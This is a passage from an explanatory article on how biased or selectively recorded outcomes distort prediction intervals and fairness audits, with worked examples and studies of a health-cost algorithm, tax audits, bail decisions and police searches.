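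A hospital where group B really did need 3 days less care could have the same database, and there the intervals would be right. No calculation on the data alone can therefore tell the two hospitals apart. That requires either information from outside the records, such as an independent examination of some patients, or an assumption about how the records were produced.

Records distort the interval more when they miss a fixed share of care than when they miss a fixed number of days. Suppose a patient in group B can be expected to need 9 days, again with a standard deviation of 2, and the hospital records two thirds of whatever she needs. The forecast drops to 6 days, which is 3 days too low, as before. But the recorded days also vary less, with a standard deviation of 1.33, so the interval narrows to 6 ± 2.19. This makes the forecast look more certain for patients whose records are worse.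 The interval contains her need only 34% of the time.

Something similar can happen when a model predicts spending instead of need. Bakalar and colleagues mention a healthcare algorithm of this kind that disadvantaged African-American patients, whose care tended to cost less than that of equally sick white patients.

### Which biases leave a trace?

Discrimination sometimes changes the outcome itself, and the data record that outcome correctly. If employers underpay women and some women default on loans as a result, the defaults are real and the lender's records are accurate. A valid interval for those recorded repayments is also valid for the repayment the lender wants to predict, however unjust the cause. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, calls this historical bias and distinguishes it from measurement bias, where the data misstate what happened. The two can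 look much the same in a dataset but need different remedies.

Measurement bias can also affect the features a model uses, and this is easier to detect. Suppose the hospital's outcome data are accurate, but patients in group B have short medical histories, so forecast errors have a standard deviation of 4 days for group B and 2 days for group A. With equally large groups and one pooled cut-off, the 90% interval is about ±5.2 days. It contains the recorded outcome for 99% of group A but only 81% of group B. Comparing coverage by group reveals this gap, and calibrating group B separately widens its interval to ±6.6 days.

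A feature that is wrong by a constant amount does not always do harm. Baumann reports simulations, first published with four co-authors in 2023, in which an admissions test understated the ability of one group of college applicants. A model given group membership learned to correct for the test's error, with a slight loss of accuracy. When the researchers withheld group membership, the model could not make this correction. Its decisions became less accurate, and they were unfair by every measure the researchers used.

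Having too few cases from a group also widens the interval, as long as the cases are missing at random. With 25 patients instead of 100, the margin of error around a rate of 30% doubles to 18 percentage points. In the simulations, randomly removing members of one group had no effect on accuracy or fairness until hardly any were left. But when selective removal left mainly people with few resources in that group's data, the model accepted far fewer of the group's members, and nothing in such a dataset shows that the better-off members are missing.

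| Source of bias | Effect on the group's interval | What a check against the records shows |
|---|---|---|
| One-way errors in outcomes that the model has learned | Moves, with the same width or a smaller one | Nothing |
| Less informative features for the group | Widens if the group has its own calibration | Low coverage if all groups share one cut-off |
| Too few cases, missing by chance | Widens | A small sample |
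| Cases missing selectively | Moves | Nothing |

### Why random errors are less dangerous

Clerks also make random mistakes, such as typing 21 days instead of 12 for one patient and 12 instead of 21 for another. Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024) found in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* that such errors in the calibration outcomes usually make the intervals too cautious.

Suppose the hospital's records for group A contain random errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 days. The model's errors in forecasting patients' actual need also have a standard deviation of 2 days. If the two kinds of error are normal and independent, the gap between forecast and record has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83 days. The 90% interval therefore widens to ±4.65 days. But actual need varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of only 2 days, so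 the interval contains actual need 98% of the time.

Einbinder and colleagues prove a general version. The interval has at least its stated coverage of the true outcome if, for every threshold t, the model's error is no more likely to be at most t when measured against the noisy record than when measured against the truth. This condition usually holds when the noise is dispersive, meaning that it spreads out the recorded outcomes. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise* (Feldman, Einbinder and colleagues, 2023) is a short summary of the work.

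Their experiments with real data fit the theory. In one, they calibrated an image classifier for 90% coverage using one person's label for each image. Roughly 5% of these labels differed from the majority label of about fifty annotators. The prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time. In another, intervals for a photograph's average beauty rating were too wide when each calibration rating averaged ten people's opinions instead of about two hundred. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) also reports intervals that were too wide after calibration on noisy outcomes.

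For group B, the model's error is |e| when measured against the records and |3 + e| when measured against need. The records therefore make the model's errors look smaller than they are, which is the reverse of what the theorem requires. This happens because the records always err on the low side, not because their errors depend on the group. For numerical outcomes, the guarantee allows noise that varies from patient to patient, and therefore from group to group, provided the noise is symmetric around zero. It also assumes that true outcomes have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and that the interval contains their median.

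When the outcome is a category, the theory requires noise that pulls the probabilities of the possible answers closer together without changing their order. Missed arrests can reverse the order and widen the gap. If someone has a 60% chance of reoffending and police catch half of all reoffenders, the chance of a recorded offence is 30%, so "will not reoffend" becomes the more likely answer in the data, at 70%.

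Einbinder and colleagues saw coverage fall in simulations with this kind of noise. With ten categories and 5% of the labels wrong, random errors raised coverage from 90% to about 94% for a model that knew the true probabilities. But coverage fell below 90% when the researchers relabelled members of the rarest categories as the most common one. They compare this to medical data in which annotators are likely to mark the few abnormal cases as normal. In simulations with numerical outcomes, coverage also dropped below the target when the errors were all positive or pulled every outcome towards the average.

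They also prove that no blanket guarantee is possible, because for any noise that changes the distribution of outcomes, some way of measuring the model's errors gives lower coverage when calibrated on noisy data than on clean data. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) likewise describes their positive results as limited to certain forms of random contamination.

Even so, Einbinder and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction can be used without modification in most practical settings. That conclusion is reasonable for the photographs they tested, because there is little reason to expect people who label pictures to err consistently in one direction. It is much less safe for arrests, medical bills or managers' ratings, where the main worry is that errors are consistently in one direction.

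One of their results helps to explain why label bias is so hard to see. When they trained the model on clean data and used biased records only for calibration, coverage no longer fell short. The same would happen at the hospital if its forecasts for group B were centred on actual need. The recorded days would then fall 3 days below the forecasts on average. Separate calibration for group B would need a half-width of about 5.6 days to contain 90% of the records, and this interval would contain actual need 99% of the time. The bias would be easy to see because the interval would be very wide, with nearly all the recorded outcomes in its lower half. It is hidden when the model has learned the same bias as the calibration data contain, which is normal because developers usually split one database into training and calibration data.

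In some applications, even a perfectly honest record-keeper could not record the intended outcome. In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) build sets of recommended treatments that should include the best one for each patient. A patient's file shows how she fared on the treatment she got, but not how she would have fared on the others. The researchers therefore calibrate against estimates of the best treatment, which they treat as noisy labels. They add controlled randomness to help the method reach the intended coverage despite errors in these labels.

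### A simulated lender

To see how a model learns a biased label, a researcher needs data that contain both the true outcome and the recorded one, and a simulation can supply them. Baumann describes a bank whose clerks are more lenient with men than with women about repayment deadlines. The women in this example are as creditworthy as the men, but fewer of them are recorded as having repaid on time.

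Each run of the simulation created 100,000 people, half of them women. A person's true creditworthiness depended on resources such as salary, a second feature such as the part of the city they lived in, and chance, but not on sex. To produce the recorded outcome, the program subtracted a penalty from every woman's underlying repayment score. The penalty ranged from 0 to 9 across runs. The researchers trained a standard machine-learning model on two thirds of the people, with sex as one of the inputs, and tested it on the rest.

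The model's scores for women stayed calibrated to the recorded outcome at every penalty size. But as the penalty grew, the scores increasingly understated women's true creditworthiness, and the model became less accurate. An auditor who had only the records would have found the model well calibrated in every run. The simulation assumes label bias, so it cannot show how common or how large such bias is in real lending.

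Attempts to make the decisions fairer mostly failed as well. The researchers adjusted the cut-offs for men and women to equalise true positive rates, false positive rates or predictive values. These measures all depend on the recorded outcome, so the adjustments equalised the wrong quantities. Baumann warns that a developer who relied on them would "judge the model as fair and accurate when it is not".

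Two remedies that ignore the recorded outcome did work. One was to approve equal shares of men and women, but it worked only if the penalty was the same for all women. In a variant where clerks were harsher on low-paid women and more generous to high-paid ones, equal approval rates left most of the other disparities in place.

The other remedy, withholding each person's sex from the model, worked in both versions. The hospital example shows why. Suppose groups A and B are equally large and have the same needs, and the model has no data that distinguishes them. Its forecasts are then 1.5 days too low for everyone, instead of 3 days too low for group B alone. Mixing the two groups' errors widens the 90% interval to about ±4.1 days, which contains actual need 90% of the time in both groups, up from 56% for group B.

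Withholding group membership works only if the other features do not reveal it. In the simulated bank, salary and district were unrelated to sex. When the researchers instead lowered one group's resources, as past discrimination might, withholding group membership had no effect on the decisions, because the resources already carried the same information. A real hospital's files contain addresses, insurance details and preferred languages, from which a model can often infer a patient's group. And if the hospital measured the features themselves badly, withholding group membership can make the model less fair, as it did with the admissions test.

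## What has happened when a real system predicted a biased stand-in?

Many real American health systems are in the same position as the hospital with too few places in its home-nursing programme. They run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs a team of nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

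Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product. Unusually for outsiders, they had its inputs and target as well as its scores, and could compare the scores with patients' later medical records.

### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. Each year the software calculated a score from the previous year's insurance claims, which list diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and it asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

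The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, so need was the intended outcome, Y*. But the developer trained the software to predict Y, a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. This was normal in the industry. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used products by how accurately they predicted cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared black and white patients who had the same score.

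| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At equal scores, black and white patients' costs differed by only 3% to 4%, so the score was well calibrated for cost in both groups. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. At equal scores, black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier medical studies, the researchers calculated that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in death rates and the HbA1c gap implies a 30% difference.

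### Why a check on cost found nothing

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients. The gap was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine why, but they list several likely reasons: some patients lack transport or cannot leave work, some distrust doctors, and some doctors treat black patients differently. They also cite an experiment that randomly assigned black patients to black or white doctors. Patients who saw a black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

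Suppose a hospital spends $10,000 a year on each chronic condition of a white patient but only $8,000 on each condition of a black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a black patient with five will both cost $40,000. An accurate model forecasts $40,000 for both and gives them the same priority, although the black patient is sicker.

An auditor who checks calibration for cost compares E[Y | S = s, G = black] with E[Y | S = s, G = white], where Y is cost, S is the score and G is the group. Both are $40,000 here. The problem appears only in the averages of Y* at that score, which are five conditions for black patients and four for white patients, and the auditor's calculation does not use Y*. Prediction intervals for cost don't reveal the problem either, however many bills the hospital collects.

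Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify automatically. But they were also much sicker, averaging 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients. An auditor who looked only at selection rates might have wrongly concluded that the software favoured Black patients.

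### Closing the gap and changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how many black patients the hospital was overlooking by simulating a selection without the gap in health. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with black patients just below it who had more chronic conditions, until black and white patients near the cut-off were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

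The increase to 46.5% is a benchmark, since the simulation used patients' actual health in the year that the software had to predict. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced this increase. When Obermeyer and colleagues actually replaced cost as the target, the change was smaller, though still large.

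For that experiment, they trained three models in the same way on two thirds of the data, excluding race, and tested them on the remaining third. One model predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted active chronic conditions. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each model.

| Model's target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of selected patients |
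|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The black share of selected patients nearly doubles from the first of these models to the last, though a developer might see little difference between them on the usual measures of accuracy.

The best argument for predicting cost is that health systems run these programmes partly to save money, but a hospital with that aim would do better to predict avoidable costs (the middle row). The evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues review suggests that the programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. The avoidable-cost model finds more of the avoidable spending than the total-cost model does, and 50% more black patients.

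Doctors had the final say on most enrolments, but they did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

### How an extra input can do harm

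Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that adding inputs to a model can make the model worse when the recorded outcome is biased. Developers often include every input they have because they expect useless ones to have no effect.

Suppose a court wants to predict offending but has only arrest records. Suppose also that the number of offences a person commits moves halfway back towards an average of six a year. Two people each had four arrests last year, one in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one.

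| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of offences that lead to arrest | 80% | 40% |
| Arrests last year | 4 | 4 |
| Offences last year | 5 | 10 |
| Expected offences this year | 5.5 | 8 |
| Expected arrests this year | 4.4 | 3.2 |

A model that uses the neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for the first person. But its ranking is backwards as a forecast of offending, because four arrests suggest fewer offences where police catch most of them. A model that uses only past arrests predicts 3.8 arrests for each person, which is also a poor forecast of offending but does not rank the two in the wrong order.

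The theorem compares the two models' errors. Let X be the inputs they share and Z the extra one. The smaller model predicts f(X) = E[Y | X] and the larger one predicts f(X, Z) = E[Y | X, Z], both trained on the recorded outcome. Then

E[(f(X, Z) − Y*)²] − E[(f(X) − Y*)²] = V − 2C

The left side is the increase in squared error for the intended outcome when the developer adds Z. On the right, V = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)] is the improvement in predicting the recorded outcome and is never negative. C = E[Cov(f(X, Z), Y* | X)] measures whether the larger model's predictions rise and fall with the intended outcome among people with the same X.

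If the records are accurate, Y equals Y* and C equals V. Adding Z then changes the squared error by −V, so it can't increase the error. With biased records, adding Z increases the error whenever C is less than half of V. In the example, with equal numbers of people from each neighbourhood, V is 0.36 and C is −0.75, so the squared error rises by 0.36 + 1.5 = 1.86.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler test for a single extra input that enters the larger model linearly. A developer should leave the input out if, among people with the same X, it is positively correlated with the recorded outcome and negatively correlated with the intended one, or the reverse. The developer can calculate the first correlation from the data but usually has to make an assumption about the second. The test can also miss harmful inputs. In the paper's artificial model of policing, with the other links set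 to a strength of 0.4, leaving neighbourhood out is better under the formulas until its own link to offending reaches about 0.38. But the test stops flagging neighbourhood at about 0.09, where its correlation with future offending turns positive.

They then used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Both models predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and the larger one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody had recorded who actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. The smaller model predicted offending better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while the larger model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Which model is better therefore depends on the assumption,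 and the simulation cannot establish which assumption is true of that county.

Their second test included a measure of the intended outcome. Using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, they trained two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, and the other had 128, without past costs or demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and it also selected more black patients. Part of its advantage may come from the choice of test, because the smaller model's remaining inputs describe current health and the test measures future diagnoses.

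*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) used the same synthetic data to examine the effect of adding race to the model. The first model predicted cost without race, and at equal scores white patients cost more than black patients. A developer who took cost to be the right outcome would want to close that gap. Adding race nearly eliminated it but widened the gap in chronic conditions, because the model could now learn that black patients tend to cost less. The change would have passed an audit based on cost even though it made the selection less fair.

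### Tax audits and speeding tickets

Researchers have found a better measure to compare with the usual one in tax enforcement as well as in hospitals. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, audits a small share of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a large cash benefit for low-income workers. It also audits a random sample of tax returns almost line by line. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used nearly 72,000 of these random audits to test different ways of choosing whom to audit. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods.

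Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited 3.00% of black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. According to public documents, its main audit programme for this credit targeted people who had claimed credits they were not entitled to. Wrongly claimed credits are only part of what people fail to pay, because some also hide income. Elzayn and colleagues calculated what the audit rates would have been if the IRS had carried out the same number of audits with other targets.

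| How the IRS chooses returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target from overclaimed credits to total underpayment reverses the disparity. Large overclaims usually involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, an error that is more common on black claimants' returns. The largest total underpayments usually involve hidden business income, and the people who hide the most are disproportionately not black. With perfect knowledge, audits aimed at total underpayment would uncover an average of $22,578 per return, compared with $9,595 for audits aimed at credits.

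This differs from the hospital case because the IRS's records of overclaimed credits could be entirely accurate and still be a narrow measure of unpaid tax. Elzayn and colleagues describe the target as a policy choice. Targeting overclaimed credits also has a practical appeal, because auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. However, the researchers found that the extra tax uncovered would exceed the extra cost.

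Prediction errors add to the disparity. The gap between black and other claimants is 1.1 percentage points when the IRS ranks returns by true overclaims but nearly 1.8 when it relies on a model's predictions. One possible reason is that the IRS uses birth certificates to check who may claim a child, and the certificates of children on black taxpayers' returns more often lack information about the father. The IRS keeps its actual selection method confidential, so the models only approximate it.

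Speeding is easier to measure than offending in general, because a phone can record a driver's speed whether or not police are watching. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) compares police citations with location data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely than white drivers to receive a citation. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) reports that the researchers found no discernible difference in how the groups drove.

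These figures are a rare direct estimate of label bias, because the comparison does not depend on anyone's judgement of who was speeding. Lyft drivers in one state may not be typical, however. An insurer that accurately predicted citations as a stand-in for dangerous driving could charge minority drivers more for the same driving.

### Health-cost models since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the software's manufacturer, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified it as Optum, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group. After the researchers contacted it, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, the black patients had a total of 48,772 more chronic conditions than the white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and training method but tried a new target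 that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues describe this as a first step towards a future version of the product.

New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the software or provide evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Optum responded that health systems and doctors could address gaps in care arising from social and economic factors, as quoted in Government Technology. The hospital's enrolment figures are a reason to doubt that this is enough, because doctors there barely changed the racial mix that the scores produced. Another vendor, Milliman (2020), adopted the study's definition of bias to test its own risk models.

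Models still often predict spending, particularly in risk adjustment, where the public insurer Medicare pays private insurers more for members with higher predicted costs. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, kept spending as the outcome but set "fair spending targets" for minority groups. In data on 4.4 million people, they met these targets both by constraining the model during training and by adjusting its predictions afterwards, without worsening the payment system's overall fit. The result depends on the targets, which have to come from a judgement about what each group should receive, because past spending is itself in dispute.

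Other researchers have tried to detect a bad target before anyone builds a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool called AEquity on the hospital data. With a sample of only 1,024 patients, balanced by race, the tool identified the least biased of the three outcomes that Obermeyer and colleagues had compared. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to start even earlier, by asking who chose the target, what the alternatives were and why a stand-in represents the real goal. They warn that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it doesn't question the target.

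### When the better measure is biased too

All these studies could compare the usual outcome with other data, such as medical records, random audits or location data. A lender or an employer often has no such data. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs at least one unbiased measure, and that without one it is unclear how to identify a biased measure.

Even the better measures have faults. Random tax audits can miss hidden income, although Elzayn and colleagues expect this to matter mainly for the rich. Diagnoses are a greater concern. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that they can reflect a clinician's judgement and a lack of resources as well as disease. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have few diagnoses as well as low costs.

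Suppose doctors had diagnosed 95% of white patients' chronic conditions but only 80% of black patients'. At the hospital's cut-off, the 3.8 diagnosed conditions for white patients would then correspond to 4 actual ones, and the 4.8 for black patients to 6. That gap is twice the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured. A model trained on diagnoses would be better than one trained on cost, but it would still give a black patient with six conditions about the same score as a white patient with five. If doctors had instead overdiagnosed black patients, the true gap would be smaller than the measured one.

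The laboratory results make this second possibility less likely, because they do not depend on a doctor's opinion of the patient. However, they are missing for people whose doctors never ordered the test or who never saw a doctor. Even a perfect count of illnesses would not quite be the intended outcome, because the programme's purpose is to help patients, and health systems only assume that the sickest will benefit most.

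## What if outcomes are recorded only for people who were approved or released?

A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a detained defendant would have missed a hearing. With selective labels like these, the calibration set contains only people whom earlier decision-makers approved or released, sometimes for reasons that the database doesn't record. This can make an interval wrong even if every recorded outcome is correct.

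### A bail example in which the bias reverses

Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants in group A and 1,000 in group B, and all their files look the same. In each group, half the defendants have a 20% risk of misconduct before trial and half have a 40% risk. Judges can tell the two kinds apart by talking to them, but nobody writes down what they notice. The judges release everyone in group A but only the defendants with a 20% risk in group B.

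| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 1,000 | 500 |
| Misconduct on record | 300 | 100 |
| Recorded rate | 30% | 20% |
| 95% confidence interval | 27% to 33% | 16% to 24% |
| Rate if judges released everyone | 30% | 30% |

The groups are equally risky, but group B, which judges treated more harshly, looks safer. A model trained on these records would score everyone in group A at 30% and everyone in group B at 20%. With a cut-off of 25%, it would detain all of A and release all of B.

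Prediction sets have the same problem. If the court calibrates separately for each group and asks for 75% coverage, the set for everyone in group B is "no misconduct", because that answer is right for 80% of the released defendants in group B. But it is right for only 60% of those the judges detained, so it is right for 70% of group B as a whole.

The set remains valid for people in group B whom the same judges later release, because those people resemble the calibration cases. It stops being valid when the court starts using the model for its presumed purpose, deciding whom to release.

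### When does a model reverse bias, and when does it inherit it?

Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved a general version of this reversal in *Bias In, Bias Out*. Their main example is police searches, where an officer learns whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only by searching. The officer searches anyone whose chance of carrying it is at least c, but lowers that threshold to c − τ for black pedestrians, so a larger τ means a more biased officer.

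Suppose pedestrians with identical files fall into three equal groups, with a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of carrying contraband, and the officer can tell the groups apart by their behaviour. If the officer's threshold for searching white pedestrians is 40%, only the 50% group is searched, and half the searches find contraband. If the threshold for black pedestrians is 20%, the officer also searches the 30% group, and 40% of searches find contraband. If the officer searched every black pedestrian, the rate would fall to 30%, the average for all three groups. Any people added by lowering the threshold are less likely to carry contraband than those already searched, so more bias against black pedestrians makes them look less likely to carry contraband in the search records.

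The result requires that outcomes exist only for the people selected, that the decision-maker hold one group to a different threshold, and that the decision draw on information missing from the data. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, which rules out cases where officers plant or ignore evidence.

The direction also depends on what the developer trains the model to predict. Suppose a lender has the same numbers as the court, with default in place of misconduct, and approves all of group A but only the safer half of group B.

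| What the model predicts | Records used | Group A | Group B | Effect of the lender's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Approved applicants | 70% | 80% | Reversed |
| Approval | All applicants | 100% | 50% | Inherited |
| Approval followed by repayment | All applicants | 70% | 40% | Inherited |

In the last row, the developer counted every rejected applicant as not repaying. Filling in missing outcomes has a different effect at the court, where detained defendants have no opportunity for misconduct. If the database records "no misconduct" for them, group B's rate drops to 10%, which exaggerates the reversal.

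Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, with more than 350,000 searches. They left the officers' stated reasons for each stop out of the final model and deleted the results of some searches to simulate different degrees of bias. As the simulated bias against black pedestrians grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer of them in the riskier half, while models that predicted the search itself, or a search that found contraband, placed more of them there. Because the bias was simulated, the exercise confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it operates in real records.

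Withholding group membership from the model can change the result. In the bail example, a model that could not distinguish the groups would score everyone at 400/1,500, or about 27%, and the reversal would disappear. The reversal would return if the model could infer the group from other details in the files.

A reversal does not make the model fair. The theorem compares models trained on more and less biased records, but does not establish that any of them treats the groups correctly. In hiring or lending, a more biased decision-maker selects fewer people from the disadvantaged group, so the model's statistical error for that group grows with the bias, even though the error is in the group's favour. In police searches, a more biased decision-maker searches more people from the group, so the error shrinks as the bias grows.

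### When discrimination leaves few or misleading records

The reversal depends on judges being able to tell who is risky. If they instead know nothing useful about group B and release 50 of its 1,000 members arbitrarily, the expected misconduct rate is the correct 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 43%. The width of this interval correctly reflects how little the court knows. The interval can still keep the group at a disadvantage, because a cautious court or lender that acts on the upper end will keep refusing people in group B and never collect the records that would narrow it.

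Missing records can also make a group look worse than it is. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) considers data that lack many of a disadvantaged group's successes, for example because successful candidates had other options. Suppose the best possible hiring rule would accept 90 people from the group, of whom 60 would do well. If two thirds of those 60 are missing from the data, 20 successes and 30 failures remain. The rule with the fewest errors on these records rejects all 90 people.

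An auditor who knows only that judges or lenders discriminated cannot predict the direction of the error in the records. The direction depends on whether people whose outcomes are missing would have done better or worse than people with the same information on file whose outcomes were recorded.

### Using lenient judges to recover missing outcomes

Some courts assign judges almost at random, which gives researchers information about the people stricter judges detained. In New York City, bail judges rotate between courtrooms and shifts, so a defendant usually gets whoever is on duty. If one judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be a fair estimate of the rate for all defendants.

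No judge releases everyone, so researchers extend the trend across judges. Suppose several judges each receive a random share of group B and release the safer defendants first. A judge who releases 80% will see a misconduct rate of 27.5% among those released, and one who releases 90% will see 28.9%. A straight line through these points reaches 30.3% at a release rate of 100%, close to the group's true rate of 30%. If the judges released only 50% and 75%, they would see misconduct rates of 20% and 26.7%, and the line would overshoot to 33.3%. The method therefore works best when some judges release nearly everyone.

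*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) applied this method to 595,186 New York cases decided by 268 judges from 2008 to 2013. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of black defendants. Among those released, the rate of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again, was 6.6 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants.

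*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), by the same three economists, estimates average misconduct risk among all defendants, released or not, at 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for black defendants, a gap of 9.0 points. The records of released defendants therefore understated the gap, as one would expect if judges had screened black defendants more strictly. Some of the gap may reflect unequal policing, because new arrests count as misconduct.

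The higher average risk explains less than half of the difference in release rates. When Arnold and colleagues compared defendants in the same court at the same time, the release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for black defendants. They attribute 4.2 of those points to judges treating white and black defendants differently even when their potential for misconduct was the same.

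In the 2021 paper, Arnold and colleagues also trained a model on released defendants, without race as an input. At the city's overall release rate of 73%, the model recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. When they ignored the missing outcomes and used only released defendants, their estimate of this gap was 1.2 points lower, so selective labels hid little of the disparity in this case.

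*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), a later study of the same court system, found that correcting for the missing outcomes cut a model's squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the disparity. New York is a favourable case because its courts release most defendants, and some judges release 85% or more. A lender that approves one applicant in five would have to extend the trend much further. Arnold and colleagues suggest applying their method to lending, but it would require loan officers who receive similar applicants and differ in how many they approve.

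A court that wants only to compare a model with its judges can avoid extrapolation. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) proposes a method called contraction, which starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge. Their outcomes are all known. Suppose that judge released 90 out of 100. The model picks the 20 riskiest of the 90 to detain, and the researcher compares misconduct among the other 70 with misconduct among the 70 whom a stricter judge released out of 100 similar defendants. Contraction cannot test a model that would release people whom even the lenient judge detained. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes newer methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues that give such evaluations a stronger statistical basis.

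### Weighting the calibration cases

If the decision depended only on information in the database, a developer can correct the interval without comparing judges. Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration case in proportion to 1/P(D = 1 | X), where D = 1 means that the outcome was recorded and X is the person's file. An approved applicant who had a one-in-four chance of approval counts as four applicants.

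Suppose a lender forecasts how much each borrower will repay. It has 100 salaried and 100 self-employed applicants, and it approves all the salaried ones and a random 25 of the self-employed. Its forecasts for salaried borrowers are off by at most $300, while its errors for self-employed borrowers are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000.

Without weights, a 90% interval must contain 112.5 of the 125 recorded outcomes. A half-width of $500 does this, since it contains all 100 salaried borrowers and half of the 25 self-employed. But among all 200 applicants, it would contain the outcomes of only 75%. With weights, each self-employed borrower counts four times, so the interval must contain 180 of 200. The half-width rises to $800, which restores coverage to 90%. (The exact method also adds a small allowance for the new applicant's own weight.)

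The guarantee is exact if the lender knows the approval probabilities and approximate if it has to estimate them. *Conformal Inference For Missing Data under Multiple Robust Learning* (2025) proposes intervals that are less sensitive to errors in the model used to fill in missing outcomes.

If the lender never approves self-employed applicants, weighting cannot help because there are no such cases to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when decision-makers used no hidden information. They propose adding artificial records for cases on which experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but if they share a bias against group B, the model will learn that bias from the added records, as in the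 second row of the lending table.

### Calibrating for the people selected

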